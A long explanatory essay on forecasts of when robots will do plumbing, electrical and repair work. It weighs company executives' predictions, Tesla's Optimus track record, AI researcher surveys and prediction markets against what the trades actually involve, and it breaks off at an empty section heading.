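# Forecasts of robots doing plumbing, electrical and repair work

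## The work of plumbers, electricians and repairers, and what a forecast must specify

Forecasts of robots doing plumbing, electrical and repair work are predictions of when machines will take over, or share in, skilled manual jobs that people still do almost entirely by hand. Robot companies, AI researchers and forecasters have given dates ranging from about two years away to several decades. They disagree about robots, but also, often without noticing, about which part of the job they mean and what would count as a robot doing it.

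### What the workers do

Three occupations in the official US statistics cover most of this work. Electricians install, maintain and repair power, lighting, communications and control systems, and held about 821,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. The Bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* gives 504,500 jobs for 2024, which includes people who fit high-pressure steam pipe as well as people who unblock drains. General maintenance and repair workers are the largest and least specialised group, with 1.62 million jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau's *General Maintenance and Repair Workers*. They look after hotels, apartment blocks and factories, and do the repairs that don't require a licensed tradesperson. Beginners start with leaky faucets and light bulbs. Plumbers and electricians usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years,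 and most states require them to hold a licence.

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, gives more detail. In O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, 86% of respondents use their hands continually or almost continually. At least once a week, 64% work in cramped spaces and 60% work in bad lighting (too dim or far too bright). Most have a lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision. The ability with the highest importance score is "problem sensitivity", noticing that something is wrong or is about to go wrong. It scores 69 out of 100, just ahead of finger dexterity and near vision at 66. When asked how automated the job is, 77% answered "not at all". In O*NET OnLine's *Electricians*, 93% gave that answer.

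These occupations combine installation in new buildings with service work, which means diagnosing, repairing or replacing things in existing buildings. The two differ greatly in how difficult they are for a robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that installing electrical systems in new buildings is often less complicated than maintaining equipment in old ones, because the wiring is easier to reach during construction. In maintenance, the worker must also find the fault before reaching it. A new apartment block also offers repetition, with the same valve in the same place on every floor, while the sinks in a street of old houses may all be different.

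Installation is an important part of both trades. Among electricians, running conduit through walls and pulling wire through it scores 91 for importance, against 73 for repairing or replacing wiring and fixtures. Among plumbers, laying underground pipe scores 80, against 66 for changing washers, mending pipes and clearing drains. The scores measure importance rather than hours, so we can't use them to work out how plumbers and electricians divide their week. But plumbing clearly includes important work besides household repairs, so robots could do much of "plumbing" as the statistics define it while household repair calls stay much as they were.

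Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, said in WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*, a radio story from the early days of ChatGPT, that robots probably could fix the plumbing in buildings if society tore them all down and rebuilt them to a plan that machines could navigate. Nobody is going to do that, but a building under construction, with open walls and current drawings, is somewhat closer to such a building than a ninety-year-old kitchen is.

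### A leaking valve under a kitchen sink

Replacing a leaking shut-off valve under a kitchen sink is a small job that shows what service work requires. Most kitchen sinks have such a valve, which lets a person stop the water to that one faucet. Home Depot's *How to Install Shutoff Valves* estimates one to two hours for fitting one, and Family Handyman estimates that doing it yourself costs under $20. The version below uses a compression fitting, in which a nut squeezes a brass ring (also called a sleeve or ferrule) onto a copper pipe to make the seal.

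1. Diagnose the leak. The worker finds where the water is coming from and decides whether the valve is to blame. This Old House lists corrosion, mineral build-up, a leaking stem and a handle that is hard to turn among the signs of a failing valve. The worker also has to identify the type of connection, partly by looking for a hexagonal nut on the side nearest the wall. If the pipe is old galvanised steel, Family Handyman's advice to the householder is to hire a plumber, because hidden rust can turn the job into a "plumbing nightmare". The step needs perception and judgement, and almost no force.

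2. Isolate the water. The main valve may be in the basement or the garage, or near the water heater or furnace, as Jadhav, in *Kitchen Shut-Off Valve Replacement*, points out. The worker turns it slowly and does not force it if it sticks, since it is all that holds back the full pressure of the city supply. A gas water heater goes to its pilot setting, an electric one loses its breakers, and two open faucets, one low in the house and one high, drain the pipes. This takes mobility and perception in a strange house, a gentle use of force, and the judgement to stop.

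3. Clear the cabinet. Jadhav gives this a single line, and a person hardly thinks about it. A robot would need the perception to recognise whatever the household keeps there, including open bottles and wet sponges, and the reach to lift it all out without a spill.

4. Loosen the corroded nut. One wrench holds the valve body still while another turns the nut, in a space where there may be little room for either. Then the old ring has to come off. If it won't slide, Family Handyman's method is to saw partway through it at an angle, stop before the blade touches the copper, and twist a screwdriver in the cut until the ring breaks. The plumbing firm Roto-Rooter, in Roto-Rooter's *How Do I Remove The Old Brass Compression Ring?*, recommends a special puller and concedes that no method is easy. Reach and force matter most here, together with a sense of how much force the pipe will stand.

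5. Fit the new valve. The worker slides on the new nut and ring, seats the valve squarely, tightens the nut until snug and then gives it another half to three-quarters of a turn. Too little and it drips; too much can damage the valve or the pipe. The step calls for fine control of force, and for enough perception to keep the parts in line.

6. Test. With the water back on, Home Depot's instructions are to let it run until the air has cleared, feel the joints with the fingers, look them over with a flashlight, and tighten until they seal. That is perception by touch as well as sight. It also takes judgement, because a joint that is dry now may not stay dry.

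7. Explain the result to the customer. What failed, what it cost, whether the matching valve on the hot side will go next. This is judgement and conversation, and the worker could do it by telephone.

Written instructions leave some of this unsettled. Family Handyman tells the reader to turn the compression nut clockwise to loosen it, while Jadhav says counter-clockwise. Both can be right, because the apparent direction depends on which side of the nut you are looking from. Krishnaswamy used almost this case to explain why spatial reasoning is hard for machines. The guides do conflict on pipe compound. Family Handyman recommends a very light coating on the ring, while Home Depot warns that compound can make the fitting leak. An experienced plumber has a habit that works, but a robot trained on both guides would still need a way to find out which one suits the valve it is working on.

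Another option is to change the part instead of improving the robot. Push-fit valves go on without tools, which removes most of the difficulty from the fifth step. But they generally need at least an inch of clean, round, square-cut pipe sticking out of the wall, and someone still has to remove the old valve.

### Terms

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks with the same body and software, whatever its shape. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. A pair of arms on a wheeled base can also be general-purpose, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A robot doesn't strictly need legs to replace a valve, though it may need them to climb stairs. A specialised robot is built for one task, such as drilling ceilings or inspecting pipes.

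Much current research on general-purpose robots uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. In the valve job, the model mostly has to get manipulation right, which means handling objects and tools, as opposed to moving around. Transfer means doing a task with objects, or in places, that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised on fifty sinks shows transfer if it manages a fifty-first in a house it has never entered, but not if it repeats its performance on the fiftieth.

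Teleoperation means that a person fully or partly controls the robot from a distance, which an observer can easily miss. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to clean cluttered, unpredictable homes. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, described a woman in the same city who tried a $30-an-hour humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics and thought it did a solid job. A human operator was controlling it remotely. If a robot replaced a valve this way, a plumber would still be controlling the work from a desk. That might be a useful service, but it would be little evidence of when plumbing will stop needing plumbers.

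### Four events that one date can refer to

The forecast "Robots will do plumbing by 2035" can refer to at least four different events, and evidence for one may be nearly useless as evidence for another.

The earliest is a single successful demonstration, in which a robot replaces a valve once on camera. The makers choose the sink and can try as often as they like before publishing. Krishnaswamy's example was a promotional video in which Atlas, a humanoid from the company Boston Dynamics, carries a bag of tools across scaffolding and throws it to a worker's level. Krishnaswamy said that in such videos "the environment is known beforehand and it's controlled", though the robot appears to improvise. A demonstration does show that the hardware can make the movements.

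Reliable work in unseen buildings is much harder to achieve. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that finish the task without human help, which tends to be lower for long jobs. If a robot completes each of the seven steps 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it finishes the whole job about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). At 99% per step, it finishes 93% of jobs. To finish 99 jobs in 100, it would need about 99.86% on every step. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent and a robot that notices a slipped wrench can try again. Some failures are also more serious than others. Giving up on a stuck nut requires a second visit, but a bad joint that passes its test can flood the kitchen overnight.

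Working in even an ordinary shop is a harder test for robots than performing in a video. In November 2026, six humanoids from the Chinese company Agibot ran a convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours, and two did not do well enough to keep their jobs, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). The trial covered only one shop for one day, whereas a service plumber may work in several unfamiliar buildings in a week.

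A reliable robot could still cost more than a person. The median US plumber earned $30.27 an hour in 2024, and the median electrician $30.38 in 2025. The robot's cost has to include the machine, its transport and repair, any remote operator, and a share of the cost of training it. Krishnaswamy imagined plumbers wearing cameras so that other plumbers could label the footage, added up the likely expense, and asked whether it wouldn't be easier to pay an actual plumber. At least one AI lab has since begun offering free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs in three cities in exchange for video of the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

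Wide use comes last. It requires factories to build the machines, firms to buy them, and states that license human plumbers to decide who is responsible for a pipe joint made by a robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 9% between 2025 and 2035, and plumbers by 4% between 2024 and 2034. These projections bear on how widely robots will be used, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that robots won't be able to do the work. A robot could reliably change valves in strangers' kitchens by 2033 without changing either figure much.

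Two forecasters can expect the same timeline and still appear to disagree. Suppose both expect the first convincing video in 2028, reliable work in unseen homes in 2033, a price below the plumber's in 2037, and robots handling half of all repair calls in 2043. (The dates are invented.) When a journalist asks when robots will do plumbing, one answers 2033 and the other 2043, and the article reports a ten-year split among experts. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If one person says 2035 and means a demonstration, and another says 2035 and means half of all repair calls, they appear to agree but hold very different views of the technology. A prediction market about robot plumbers has to define the event in its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes, but most public statements leave it undefined. To be checkable, a forecast needs to specify the event, whether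 it covers new buildings or old ones, and how much remote human help it allows.

None of the four events requires a robot to replace the whole worker. Trades already divide their labour. The tasks in *Helpers--Pipelayers, Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* include drilling holes for pipes, mounting brackets and hangers, and carrying materials to the work site. A robot could do some of this without diagnosing a leak. Building sites are the easiest place for robots to start, and the trade magazine Contractor (2026) reported that contractors' adoption of jobsite robots more than doubled in 2026. In the sink example, a robot might clear the cabinet and hold the light, or keep the valve body still while the plumber turns the nut. The value of this help depends on the setting. On a large site, a contractor can give robots all the ceiling drilling and send fewer people. On a repair call, the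 plumber still has to drive to the house, so a robot that does three of the seven steps may shorten the visit by twenty minutes but not eliminate it.

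## What robot companies and investors have predicted

In August 2026 David Reger, chief executive of the German company Neura Robotics, said that robots would take over every physical task in the next two to five years. "There will be no exceptions," he added, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. The forecast doesn't mention plumbing, but taken literally it includes fixing leaking valves, blocked drains and dead sockets, in old houses as well as new flats, by August 2031 at the latest. It also implies wide use, because robots haven't taken over a task if people still do most of it.

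Reger made a much weaker claim in *The robotics tipping point*, an interview with McKinsey, where he said that people can eventually teach robots most physical tasks. He gave no date and allowed for exceptions, and a robot that has learned a task may still be too slow or expensive to hire. Neura has only started building what it calls Neura Gyms, where people remotely control robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids so that the machines can learn from real conditions as well as simulated ones.

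### Predictions about physical work in general

Elon Musk, whose car company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, has made several forecasts that are hard to reconcile. In September 2026 he predicted more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*). He told an investment forum in Washington that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years, though an economist in the same article doubted the timing because robots are still costly and specialised (Fortune, 2026). On Joe Rogan's podcast in autumn 2025, he said he expected AI to take computer jobs first and physical jobs to last much longer (eWeek, *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs*). Yet in January 2026 he said on another podcast that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are human surgeons (Fortune,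 2026).

Even if the surgery forecast came true on time, it would be little evidence that robots could soon do repairs in old houses. A robot as dexterous as a surgeon could presumably turn a compression nut, but an operating theatre is designed for the work, with good light and space to stand. A plumber in an old house may have neither, and may have to find the main valve before starting.

The investor Vinod Khosla has brought forward his forecast date for a billion bipedal robots. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Predicts There Will Be A Billion Bipedal Robots* gave his timeframe as 25 years. His slides *Plausible tomorrows* (Khosla, 2024) placed a billion "bipedal (and other)" robots between 2035 and 2049. By March 2026 he expected a billion bipedal robots within a decade, according to Fortune (2026). In a second Fortune (2026) article that month, the manual jobs he named were farm labour,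 assembly-line work and retail.

Jian Zhou, who founded and runs the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech, gives a much longer timeline. DIGITIMES's *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026) reported his view that humanoids will gradually take over most physical and repetitive work within 20 years. Zhou and Reger both sell robots and made their statements within two months of each other, but the latest dates in their forecasts are 15 years apart.

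### Predictions about factories, homes and costs

Companies describe a narrower set of jobs for the robots they are about to sell. On Tesla's October earnings call, Musk said he now expects to deliver Optimus to outside companies around the end of 2027, first for hazardous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). An executive of Agibot, the company behind the Shanghai shop trial, also spoke of manufacturing and dangerous jobs, with teaching children as a more distant prospect (Richards, 2026, *Chinese robotics company Agibot says humanoids could take over ‘dangerous’ jobs*).

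Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were less than five years from wide use in manufacturing, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). When asked in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability, he answered "This year", TechSpot (2026) reported. In the same session he called fine motor skills extremely hard, because hands are hard to build and robots lack touch. He expected whole-body movement to improve first, then grasping, then fine dexterity. Plumbers need all three at once, and they need fine dexterity to loosen a corroded nut without bending the pipe.

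Huang expects the skilled trades to benefit from AI. In September 2026 he said AI would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, including some for people who want to make things with their hands (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of human-level robots "This year", because someone who began a four- or five-year electrical apprenticeship that month would qualify in 2030 or 2031, well after the robots were due. The two views are compatible if robots stay in factories during those years, or if demand for electricians grows faster than robots can meet it.

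Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, has focused mainly on household chores. In July 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, told TIME that general robotics could be solved within 24 months. OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many* quoted him around the same time as saying that useful work in homes was "single-digit years away". By February 2026 he had a nearer goal of putting a robot into a home it had not seen before by the end of the year and having it do fairly long jobs. Lobstercast's *The Humanoid Takeover* (2026) added that Figure would count how often a person had to intervene, whether once an hour, a day or a week. Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* described the goal as days of useful work with minimal help, compared with four to five hours of continuous operation at the time of writing.

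This is one of the few company forecasts that include a measure, though Adcock didn't say what score would count as passing. Fitting a shut-off valve takes a person one or two hours, so a robot that needed help every hour would need it on nearly every such job. *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (2026) reports that the chores Adcock has in mind are laundry, dishes and tidying. Some mistakes in these chores, such as a badly folded shirt, are easy to correct.

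Google DeepMind, which also builds AI models for robots, has been less specific. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in April 2025 that robots with real-world capabilities could emerge within the next decade, according to ICAI's *Humanoid Robots and AGI*. In 2021 the company's robotics chief said that robotics was ten years behind the rest of AI, according to Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025). If that lag had held, robotics would reach its equivalent of ChatGPT's late-2022 release in late 2032.

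At the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China, Chinese industry figures disagreed in March 2026 about when humanoid robots would reach the market at scale. Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market* (2026) reported forecasts ranging from two to ten years. The individual dates come from an AI-generated digest attached to the article. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, expected a tipping point by 2027, as robot training data grows from 100,000 hours to 10 million and a definitive technical approach emerges. Chen Jianyu, founder of Robot Era, put commercial viability five to ten years away. He argued that factories need more reliability than robots have, and that homes need robots that can work in places where nobody has trained them. Shao Hao of the smartphone maker Vivo expected the breakthrough to take ten years. He said that robot data has more than 60 dimensions and that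 nobody can get it cheaply in bulk. Wang and Shao disagree mainly about how fast the data will grow, which an outsider could check in 2027.

The consultancy Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years at a cost that rivals or beats human labour. Its brief's funding figures end in 2024, so the five years probably end around 2030. Bain's list of suitable fields includes construction and "cleaning and maintenance". The second category probably includes few repairers, because Bain drew on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey, which has a similarly named group for janitors, maids and groundskeepers and places plumbers and electricians under construction. Bain also tells most companies that it is too soon to deploy significant capital. Daniel Kuepper of BCG, another consultancy, expects about 70% of manufacturing operations to be largely autonomous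 by 2050, according to a World Economic Forum podcast. Robots seem unlikely to be able to do every plumbing job by 2031 if nearly a third of manufacturing operations will still depend on people in 2050.

| Who, and when | Date predicted | Event | Work named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reger, Aug 2026 | 2028–2031 | Wide use | Every physical task |
| Musk, Sept 2026 | By 2036 | Wide use, counted in robots | None |
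| Musk, Oct 2026 | End of 2027 | First outside deliveries (none of the four) | Industrial jobs |
| Khosla, Mar 2026 | By 2036 | Wide use, counted in robots | Farms, assembly lines, retail |
| Zhou, July 2026 | By 2046 | Wide use | Physical and repetitive work |
| Huang, Mar 2025 | Before Mar 2030 | Wide use | Factories |
| Huang, Jan 2026 | 2026 | Human-level ability, undefined | None |
| Adcock, Feb 2026 | End of 2026 | Between a demonstration and reliable work in an unseen building | Household chores |
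| Hassabis, Apr 2025 | By 2035 | Unclear | None |
| Wang, Mar 2026 | 2027 | "Tipping point", undefined | None |
| Chen, Mar 2026 | 2031–2036 | Commercial viability, closest to a competitive cost | Factories and homes |
| Shao, Mar 2026 | 2036 | "Breakthrough", undefined | None |
| Bain, about 2025 | About 2030 | Cost at or below a person's | Includes construction and maintenance |

None of these predictions mentions plumbers or electricians. A reader who wants a date for the trades has to extrapolate from a forecast about factories or laundry, or take a statement about all physical work literally.

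### Musk's dates for Optimus since 2021

Musk has given many dates for Optimus that can be checked against what happened, and Tesla met the first. In August 2021, at an event where a person in a skintight suit stood in for the robot, he said Tesla would show a prototype the following year. Hetzner (2022) reported in *Elon Musk delays Tesla’s A.I. Day to finish work on the Optimus* that Tesla postponed its 2022 AI Day to finish the prototype. Tesla then showed a working prototype on stage.

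In September 2022 Tesla was looking to deploy thousands of its Optimus robots in its factories and elsewhere, according to *Elon Musk is getting ready to unleash an army of humanoid robots* (Prakash, 2022). New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* lists a target of thousands in factories by the end of 2023, which Tesla missed. In April 2024 Musk said Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, with deliveries to other companies from 2025. Three months later he postponed the factory work to 2025 and the deliveries to 2026 (Morris, 2024).

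In January 2025 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. By August the reported target was 5,000 and Tesla had built a few hundred, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025). Musk had once promised that Optimus would do useful work in Tesla's factories in 2024, but Electrek reported that he admitted in January 2026 that none of the robots was doing so.

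Tesla's target for 2026 was 50,000 to 100,000 robots, according to Sacra's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*. Schurman (2026) reported in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* that in early October the company was still planning to increase production to 1,000 a week. If it had reached that rate on the day of the report, it would have built about 12,000 by the end of December. On the October earnings call, Musk said that early production had started on a line designed for a million robots a year, and that reaching full speed would take at least another year. His latest date for large-scale production is around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

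The date for deliveries outside Tesla shows the slippage most clearly. In April 2024, Musk promised them for 2025, which was between 8 and 20 months away. In October 2026, they were still about 14 months away. If he originally meant the end of 2025, the wait has shrunk by six months in two and a half years, and at that pace deliveries would begin in about August 2032. If he meant the middle of 2025, the wait hasn't shrunk at all. I wouldn't put much weight on either extrapolation, since Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, but they give a sense of how unreliable a date of "next year" has been.

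New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* lists 11 promises and counts only the prototype as a clear success. This makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because the list includes a unit cost of under $20,000, which Tesla may still reach, as well as deadlines that have passed. The unfulfilled promise closest to a plumber's work is autonomous tool use.

Musk's forecasts for self-driving taxis suggest that such predictions can come true years late and on a much smaller scale. In 2019 he promised a million of the taxis by 2020. Tesla started a trial with about a dozen cars in Austin in June 2025, according to Verdict.

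### Other companies' records

1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, came much closer to its target date than Tesla did. In June 2025 it was aiming for a consumer launch by the end of the year and had built roughly 100 robots, according to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025). Sifted reported that at launch, US buyers could order a NEO for delivery in 2026, while buyers in other countries would have to wait until 2027. 1X therefore met its target only if taking orders counts as a launch. The target was for selling a product, which 1X could do while remote operators still helped with some of the chores.

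Huang's forecasts are harder to score. He said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later that it was nearly here, according to Goldman (2026) in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics*. Neither phrase gives a date to check. The forecast of human-level ability "this year" is easier to test, and less than four weeks remain. It looks very unlikely to come true, because in October Musk and a Tesla engineer were still describing the hand as one of the hardest parts of the robot to get right. Adcock's goal of long jobs in an unseen home has the same deadline, and his 24-month forecast for general robotics ends in July 2027.

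### How much weight to give a company's date

Company executives know things that outsiders don't, including which attempts failed and what the next model can do. According to Electrek, Tesla said it delayed unveiling its third-generation Optimus partly to keep it secret from competitors, who study its videos frame by frame. Executives also control some of what they predict. When Musk forecasts a production line, he can order the machinery, and Tesla is building a second Optimus factory in Texas. Spending that much is decent evidence that he believes in the product, but weaker evidence that the robots will work.

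They also have a great deal to gain from predicting early dates. Neura raised 120 million euros in January 2025 after showing investors an order backlog that it valued at over a billion, according to Porsche. Sacra's *Figure AI* records that Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion in February 2024 to $39 billion in September 2025. Nvidia invested in the later round, so Huang has a stake in robot makers as well as chips to sell them. Sacra judged that revenue across the humanoid industry was still minimal and that companies were mostly promoting pilots and letters of intent. A valuation like Figure's therefore depends almost entirely on what people expect robots to do later. Tesla's car deliveries were falling when Musk said that Optimus would eventually make up 80% of the company's value, as Axios' *Musk* (2025) pointed out.

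Founders' forecasts can be sincere and still lean optimistic. People who think useful humanoids are 30 years away don't usually found humanoid companies, so the founders journalists can interview are mostly optimists. But self-interest doesn't always lead to a short forecast, since Zhou has humanoids to sell and says 20 years.

On the October call, Musk said that the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability were all unsolved, including how to keep the robot from wearing out after a month. He explained that its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does. These statements deserve more trust because he had an interest in playing the problems down. They are also the problems that matter most for work under a sink, which is hard on hands and where a worn finger would mean a second visit.

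At best, a company's statements show what it is building, which customers it wants first and what its engineers haven't solved. Its date is most useful as an estimate of the earliest its own product is likely to arrive, because companies' incentives and Tesla's record both suggest that products will arrive later than announced. The product could still arrive sooner if progress in AI speeds up, or another firm could release one first. For the trades, the order in which companies plan to take on jobs may be more informative than their dates. Tesla plans to start with industrial jobs and Figure wants robots to do laundry and dishes, and neither has announced a date for a robot that repairs plumbing.

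## Surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Unlike the company forecasts, a large survey of AI researchers covered an electrician's work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which in October 2023 asked 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would be able to do various tasks, including wiring a new house. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do this within 17 years, or by about autumn 2040.

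Most respondents to such surveys are not trying to sell robots, and averaging their guesses cancels out some of their errors. It does not remove errors they share, and AI researchers may well share some about robots.

### The question about wiring a house

The survey described a machine that gets a one-sentence description of the job and the same information a person would get, such as details of the house. It must then "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans". This leaves out most of what makes service work hard, because the walls are open and there is no fault to find. But the machine must do the whole installation, so a robot that only drilled the holes or pulled the cable would not count.

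In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the definition of "feasible" that respondents saw. A task counts as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it within a year of starting, whether or not any lab would choose to. The forecast date therefore comes before even a demonstration. Wiring a house could become feasible in 2040 and be demonstrated in 2041 by a robot that still costs ten times as much as an electrician. The forecast is also hard to check, because nobody can see that a lab could have built something and didn't.

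The 17-year figure comes from around 250 of the 2,778 respondents, because each saw only four of the 39 tasks. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, most of them for a $50 reward, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. None of the six venues focuses mainly on robotics. The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2023, but many of them may have known little about electrical wiring or robot hands.

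Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the curves. The average crosses 50% at 17 years, though no respondent necessarily gave that answer. Individual answers varied widely on the questions for which details have been published. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the answers on when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. The middle half of respondents put the chance of this by 2043 at between 30% and 90%. If opinions on wiring were similarly divided, 2040 is the midpoint of widely differing forecasts, and most researchers would not defend it as the date.

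The researchers put only six tasks more than ten years away, and wiring was the only one that required manual work. The others were two tasks in mathematics, two in machine-learning research, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The researchers gave folding laundry and assembling LEGO at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

The wiring question was new in 2023, but the laundry and LEGO questions had also been asked in 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the researchers' date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their dates for laundry and LEGO hardly moved, so they evidently did not think that progress in writing had brought machines much closer to doing these physical tasks. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the laundry date moved 0.7 years earlier and the LEGO date 0.4 years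 later, and neither change was distinguishable from chance.

AI Impacts, the research group that leads the surveys, held another round in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". Until those results appear, the wiring forecast rests on opinions that are three years old.

### How wording changes the date

Half of the respondents named the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of its happening within 10, 20 and 50 years (or 40, for one question), and their answers implied much later dates. For machines outperforming people at every task, the year with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had found an effect of similar size among 296 researchers in 2019.

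The published wiring figure of 17 years, or 2040, gives equal weight to both question formats. If wiring answers differed between formats in the same proportion as answers to the every-task question, whose combined answer was 24 years, one format would give about 12 years for wiring (2035) and the other about 24 (2047). The true gap for wiring may be larger or smaller, but there is no good reason to treat 2040 as precise to within five years.

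Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a bigger effect. The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but one possibility they suggest is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations and forget it when they think about tasks. If so, the earlier date, which is quoted more often, is little help in predicting when machines could do plumbing, because many of the researchers who gave it overlooked physical work.

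The survey also asked AI researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Construction and repair did not make the top five, so the later date doesn't show that AI researchers expect the trades to be automated last.

The survey's results also depend on how the experts' answers are combined. The survey team averaged probabilities, which gives optimists a lot of influence over the early years. Adamczewski instead took the median and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. This moved the date by which full automation has a 20% chance to 2048, from 2031 on the task question alone. The date for an 80% chance barely changed, from 2110 to 2103. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better choice,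 and thought it more important to show how much the experts disagreed.

### A bet on a robot plumber

Manifold's *Will a robot be created that can fully substitute for a plumber* is the most direct forecast about plumbing. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. In February 2026, the price implied a 65% chance that such a robot would exist before 1 January 2040.

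The resolution criteria require a robot that can climb ladders, work in confined spaces, solder, thread pipe, and find and repair leaks, blockages and faulty water heaters. It must also install gas lines and bathrooms, handle unfamiliar plumbing, explain the problem to the customer and estimate the cost. At least two independent organisations must validate its performance, and there must be documented use on real jobs, at a quality and efficiency comparable to a human plumber's. The market's creator decides whether the criteria have been met.

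The criteria don't specify a price or a number of robots. Ten robots that cost a million dollars each could qualify if they did good work and their customers were satisfied. Of the four events, the market covers reliable work in unseen buildings, and it doesn't require competitive cost or wide use. Traders have asked whether it includes repairs as well as new buildings, and commercial work as well as homes. The criteria mention all of these, but they don't settle whether a team of different robots would count, which another trader asked.

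The market's 65% for the plumber before 2040 is remarkably high compared with the researchers' answer of about 50% on wiring. The plumber must also handle old buildings, gas and customers, so a laboratory that could build it could almost certainly build a robot to wire a new house. Anyone who gives the plumber 65% should therefore give the wiring robot a good deal more. Some of the difference may reflect progress, because the Manifold price is more than two years newer. Some may be noise, because about 190 people had traded in the market and their bets came to about 25,000 units of play money, as much as Manifold gives to 25 new users. A few enthusiasts can hold a price like that in place for years, because correcting it would tie up a sceptic's play money until 2040 for a modest gain.

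### Household robots and cheap robots

More people have forecast robots that do chores than robots that do plumbing. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 53% chance in November 2025 that such a robot would exist before 2030, and a 49% chance a month later. Together with the plumber market, these probabilities imply that a robot able to replace a plumber will probably arrive less than ten years after a general household robot. That seems quick for the step from clearing a table to soldering a pipe inside a wall, although both jobs might use the same hands and much of the same software.

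Forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities without betting, gave a somewhat later date on a similar question. They expected a reliable and general household robot in mid-2032, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Forecasts about prices have moved faster. One Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. In October 2025 the forecast was 45%, as shown on the page of a related question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). By July 2026 it had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters, on the question's own page, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*. The reasons listed there included that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, and that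 Chinese mass production was driving prices down.

A robot that learns from video could in principle learn from the footage that one AI lab now collects in exchange for free repairs. But the headline question sets no standard for what the robot must learn, so a $15,000 robot that could learn to fold towels from a video might qualify. The forecast is mostly about the price of hardware, which is only part of the cost of a repair visit by a robot.

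On the question about sales, forecasters estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. Only 23 people had contributed, and 1X had built only about 100 of its home robots by mid-2025.

### Scenarios for 2030

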